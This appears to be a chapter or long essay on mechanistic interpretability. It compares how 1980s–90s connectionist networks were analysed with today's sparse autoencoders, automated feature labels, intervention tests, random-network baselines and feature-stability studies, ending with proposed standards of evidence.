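McCoy and colleagues started from symbols and tested whether a language model's activity fitted them. Most researchers who study the inside of language models instead record activity, look for structure in it, and then try to say what the structure stands for, as the connectionists of the 1980s did. This field is now called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, counts Hinton's family trees, Elman's principal components and the automata of Giles and colleagues as part of its history.

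| Task | 1980s and 1990s | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Finding groups | Cluster trees, principal components, bands in the activity of single units | Sparse autoencoders, and grouping of whole activity patterns |
| Naming them | A researcher reads the items in each group | A language model reads the passages that activate a feature and writes a label |
| Checking their use | Output weights and contributions, with few changes to the activity itself | Removing, exchanging or adding activity and observing the output |
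| Comparing networks | Cluster trees from a few random starts, distances between items | Matching thousands of features across many random starts |

Automated labels, routine interventions and the scale of analysis are new. The logic network had ten hidden units, which its analysts could study one by one. Today, an analysis of a single layer may produce over 100,000 features.

### Sparse autoencoders

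A unit in a large language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activity space, which works because only a few features are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to recover these directions. It passes an activation vector into a hidden layer many times larger than the vector, keeps almost all of that layer at zero, and rebuilds the vector as a sum:

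activation vector ≈ (activity₁ × direction₁) + (activity₂ × direction₂) + … + constant

The activities are never negative. Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that determine the activities, to reduce

squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the activities)

where λ sets the cost of using features. Some versions have no such penalty and simply keep the largest activities, for instance the top 32 or 64.

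Suppose a layer has two units and their activation vector is (1.2, 1.6). With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the autoencoder needs activities of 1.2 and 1.6, and the penalty is 2.8λ. If it also has the direction (0.6, 0.8), a single activity of 2 gives the same vector with a penalty of 2λ, so training favours that solution. Principal component analysis cannot find all three directions, because it finds at most one per unit and those it finds are all at right angles to each other. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on vectors of 2,304 numbers from Google's model Gemma-2-2B.

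There are too many features to name by hand, so researchers give a language model the passages in which a feature is most active and have it write a description, such as "adverbs of frequency". Unlike the labels on the old cluster trees, these descriptions are scored. Researchers give a language model the description and a mixed set of passages, and it has to pick out the passages that activate the feature.

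Researchers test whether a feature matters by changing the activity while the model runs. They may set the feature to zero, replace its activity with that from another input, or push the activation vector further along the feature's direction. From their interpretation of the feature, they can predict how each change should affect the output. The networks of the 1980s and 1990s were small enough for such experiments, but their analysts seldom reported any.

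### Chunks of activity

Some current work again groups whole activity patterns instead of splitting them into features. In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next letter in sequences that contained ABCD. They clustered each hidden unit's activity into a few levels and wrote the network's state at each step as a string of level numbers. They then merged strings that often followed one another into chunks. Giles and colleagues had also divided each unit's range, but into equal parts instead of by clustering.

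Wu and colleagues then exchanged hidden states. When they inserted the state for A and presented B, the network predicted C, and the corresponding exchanges for the next two letters also gave the expected predictions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each of these letters has only one successor in the sequence and a network could have predicted it while ignoring its hidden state.

For large language models, the researchers averaged the activity over all occurrences of a word, as Elman had done, and kept only the units whose activity stayed close to the average every time. Inducing these patterns changed what the models wrote. The researchers acknowledge that averaging works less well if a model uses different patterns for a word in different contexts, as Elman found his network did for *boy*.

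### Notes and numbers in circles

One finding about music has a close counterpart in recent work on arithmetic. The chord network discussed earlier, from *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music*, had to identify 12 types of four-note chord in all 12 keys. After 7,236 passes, its seven hidden units had sorted the notes into what Dawson calls "strange circles".

Such a circle contains the notes reached by repeating a single interval. Steps of two semitones from C lead through D, E, F sharp, G sharp and A sharp back to C, and the other six notes form a second circle. The hidden unit described earlier had positive weights for the notes in one of these circles and negative weights for those in the other. Within each circle, notes six semitones apart had identical weights.

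Networks that learn modular addition also arrange their inputs in circles. Modular addition starts again from zero after a fixed number, as the hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. It represented each number *n* by positions on a few circles:

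cos(360° × k × n / 113) and sin(360° × k × n / 113)

The whole number *k*, the frequency, is how many times the numbers go round the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which takes only multiplication and addition:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

On a 12-hour clock with a frequency of 1, the number 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The angle-addition formulas give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°, which is two o'clock.

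Dawson's alternating weights follow the same kind of wave. With 12 notes and a frequency of 6, the cosine is 1 for C, −1 for C sharp, 1 for D, and so on around the octave. The hidden unit's weights have this pattern, apart from some variation in size. In both networks, each item had its own input unit, so the circular order had to come from the task. Moving a chord up a semitone leaves its type unchanged, and in the addition task, adding one to either number adds one to the answer.

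The circles differ in whether they keep every input distinct. Because 2 and 6 divide 12, steps of two or six semitones return to the start before reaching every note. They form several small circles, and the chord network can treat the notes in each as equivalent. The number 113 is prime, so steps of any size pass through all the numbers, and each number keeps its own position. The positions must be distinct because the sum depends on exactly which numbers the network receives.

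Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing particular frequencies from the network. Dawson's account relies on weights and bands, which show what makes a hidden unit respond but less about how the unit affects the network's answer.

### Structure in the data or the method

An analyst may credit training with structure that comes from the inputs or from the method of analysis. A table of spellings reproduced much of the arrangement of NETtalk's vowels, and counts of neighbouring words reproduced the separation of nouns and verbs that Elman found in his network. Wu and colleagues' work is open to the same objection. They start from the hypothesis that a network's activity mirrors regularities in its training data, and one could look for those regularities in the data directly.

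*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares trained networks with random ones, a comparison that is missing for NETtalk. The researchers fitted autoencoders to open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. For the largest model, automated labels scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained model. As a control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random input vector, and the scores fell almost to chance.

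A likely reason is that random weights scramble the code for a word without destroying it. Suppose an activation vector equals *Dz*, where *z* lists the activities of the features and the columns of *D* are their directions. A layer with random weights *W* turns this into

W(Dz) = (WD)z

The list *z* is unchanged and only the directions are new, so an autoencoder can still find the features. Real layers are not purely linear, but Heap and colleagues found in a toy example that much of the structure also remained after a nonlinear layer.

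The trained model had still learned something that the label scores did not measure. Its features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every layer.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. One version fixed the features' directions at random values. Another let each direction move only while its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. A third fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated labelling, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On causal editing, which tests whether changing features produces precise changes in the model's answers, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained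 ones 0.72.

The version with limited movement had more freedom than its description suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This version's features were therefore partly learned. The results are better evidence that the tests are too easy than that training an autoencoder adds nothing.

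Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activation vectors from 3,200 features they had chosen. When the features occurred at different frequencies, three of the four common types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of them, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features.

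*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found spots in a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The analysis had not corrected for the large number of spots tested. The paper collects cases in which interpretability methods, including causal ones, produced plausible explanations of random networks. Its main practical advice is to also run each analysis on a randomised copy of the network.

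The objection applies less to present methods when researchers compare the trained network with a randomised copy, which is easy to make. They can then base claims about learning on the difference between the two results. The objection still applies in full to automated labels produced without this comparison.

### Different features from the same activity

Repeating the analysis may produce different units. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found no matching units in three versions of NETtalk, but the networks differed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model fixed and changed only the autoencoder's random starting weights, and the autoencoders still learned different features.

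"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random seed. It pairs the features of two autoencoders to maximise total similarity, and counts a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Two autoencoders with 32,768 features shared 42 per cent of them on one layer of Pythia 160M, and two with 131,000 features shared 30 per cent on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a run's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these had high-scoring labels, so a convincing label does not mean that another run would find the feature.

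Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. With a somewhat looser matching rule, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs on average, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

The model's predictions depended mostly on the stable features. Removing some of these harmed the predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more unstable features because those are active less often. The unstable features still occupied much the same part of activity space in every run, so they were not pure noise.

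A small example shows how this is possible. One run might use the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). No direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so with a threshold of 0.7 the runs share no features. Yet the two sets can express exactly the same vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise unstable features by their direction, and it worked almost as well on other runs as on the run it was trained on.

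The number of features also matters, as the number of cells did in Kolen's objection to extracted automata. A small autoencoder may have one feature for *bank*, while a larger one has separate features for a financial bank and a river bank. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that a network has no single correct decomposition and that researchers should judge each one by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. This is sensible for practical work, but anyone who accepts it cannot treat one list of features as the network's own vocabulary.

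This objection therefore also applies to single features, although much less to the stable ones. Claims about the space a group of features occupies are less vulnerable to it, as claims about groups of units were for NETtalk.

Barez and colleagues find support for the view that similar algorithms recur across different language models, but less support for the stronger view that the models' internal representations converge.

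### Readable but unused

A pattern that an analyst finds in a network may not affect what the network does. Elman's network, for example, represented some relative clauses differently even though they called for the same predictions. Present methods address this objection better than they address the others, because researchers can test it directly by intervening on the network, as they did with the DISCOVER edits to GPT-OSS.

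Researchers can still show that a component matters without learning what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call whether a component matters its causal relevance and what it does its causal role, and illustrate the difference with zebra finches. Silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions that can function without the silenced one. Language models can also partly compensate when researchers disable some of their attention heads.

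Barez and colleagues recommend measuring necessity and sufficiency separately:

necessity = 1 − (score without the component ÷ original score)

sufficiency = score with only the component intact ÷ original score

Suppose two components can each produce the right answer alone, and the original score is 1. Removing either one leaves the score at 1, so each has a necessity of 0. Keeping only one of them also leaves the score at 1, so each has a sufficiency of 1. Someone who ran only removal experiments would conclude that neither component mattered. Stich raised the same difficulty with his example of Inspector Clouseau.

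In the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, partly random features worked as well as fully trained ones for editing a model's answers. Successful editing therefore shows that researchers can control the model through a direction, but not that the model normally uses that direction as a unit.

### The features left out

Analysts may report only the units that make sense to them. Barez and colleagues list this among the field's current faults, along with missing baselines and unreported failures. Automated labelling helps because it can cover every feature. Paulo and Belrose had a language model label all the features of two autoencoders and published the distribution of scores. The average score was 0.72, with a quarter of the labels below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. The test used equal numbers of passages that did and did not activate the feature, so guessing would be right half the time.

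Features without an obvious meaning can turn out to be important. Some are active on between a tenth and half of all tokens, and researchers suspected that these were by-products of training the autoencoder. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the part of Gemma 2 2B's activity that these features represent and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. The new autoencoder learned almost no features that were active this often. Removing the part represented by an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the frequently active features came from the language model rather than from training the autoencoder.

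Sun and colleagues also found functions for many of these features. Some tracked the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, some made words starting with a particular letter more likely, and a few affected how concentrated the model's next-word probabilities were. Bechtel and Abrahamsen had suggested that the uninterpretable bands in the logic network might serve a useful function, and these results make that more plausible.

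Some activity is missing from the list of features altogether. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced the output of one type of component in every layer of an 18-layer language model with sums of learned features. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Present methods reduce the problem of selective reporting because they can measure how much an interpretation leaves out, but that amount is often large.

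### Labels outside their context

A label may be correct only for the inputs that the analyst examined. Berkeley's rule for modus ponens, for example, is supported only by the logic network's training problems. Similarly, a language model feature labelled "words that start with S" may not respond to *short* because a more specific feature for *short* responds instead.

Sun and colleagues found pairs of features with opposite directions, and the meaning of these features seemed to change from text to text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

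The researchers pushed the model's activity towards one member of a pair, let the model continue the text, and had another language model judge which member's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that worked best, the judge rated 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. A label such as "casino facts" would therefore have passed a causal test in the original text but been useless in other texts.

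Williams and colleagues point out that "feature" can mean either something inside the model, which philosophers call the vehicle, or what that thing represents, which they call its content. In these pairs, the vehicle stays the same while its content seems to change. Sun and colleagues compare the pairs to registers, the small memory cells in a computer that hold different values at different times. If they are right, the fact that no fixed label fits the pairs may be a sign of something like a variable, which Marcus thought networks lacked. But they acknowledge that the pairs might instead represent a general property that nobody has managed to describe.

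This objection still largely applies to present methods. Automated labels may make the problem worse, because they are usually based on the passages in which a feature is most active, and its weaker responses may follow a different pattern. A label that scores well on familiar text still needs to be tested on new kinds of text, which is now easy to do.

### Standards of evidence in 2026

Barez and colleagues propose judging every interpretation in five respects:

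- whether the importance it gives a component matches the effect of changing that component
- how much of the behaviour it accounts for
- whether it survives new random seeds, settings and wordings
- whether the component is necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- whether the explanation helps people predict or correct what the model does

They recommend choosing the baselines before the analysis and reporting all five results, including unfavourable ones. In a removal experiment, for instance, the baseline would be the effect of removing random components of the same size. They concede that any threshold for success is partly arbitrary and that the full set of tests may take too many resources for large studies.

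Hu and colleagues are more concerned with the order of the reasoning. They advise researchers to treat the choice of unit, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit of several components, as a hypothesis that later results may overturn. They recommend first establishing what each component does, then changing one and measuring the others to see how they depend on one another. If the findings vary between runs, a larger unit may be the right one to describe.

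NETtalk's division between vowels and consonants would do well on stability, but there is little evidence about the other four respects.

A feature that passed all these tests might still not be a symbol in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, because none of the tests requires the same component to work in more than one role. Testing for that requires separate experiments, such as the DISCOVER tests with withheld combinations.
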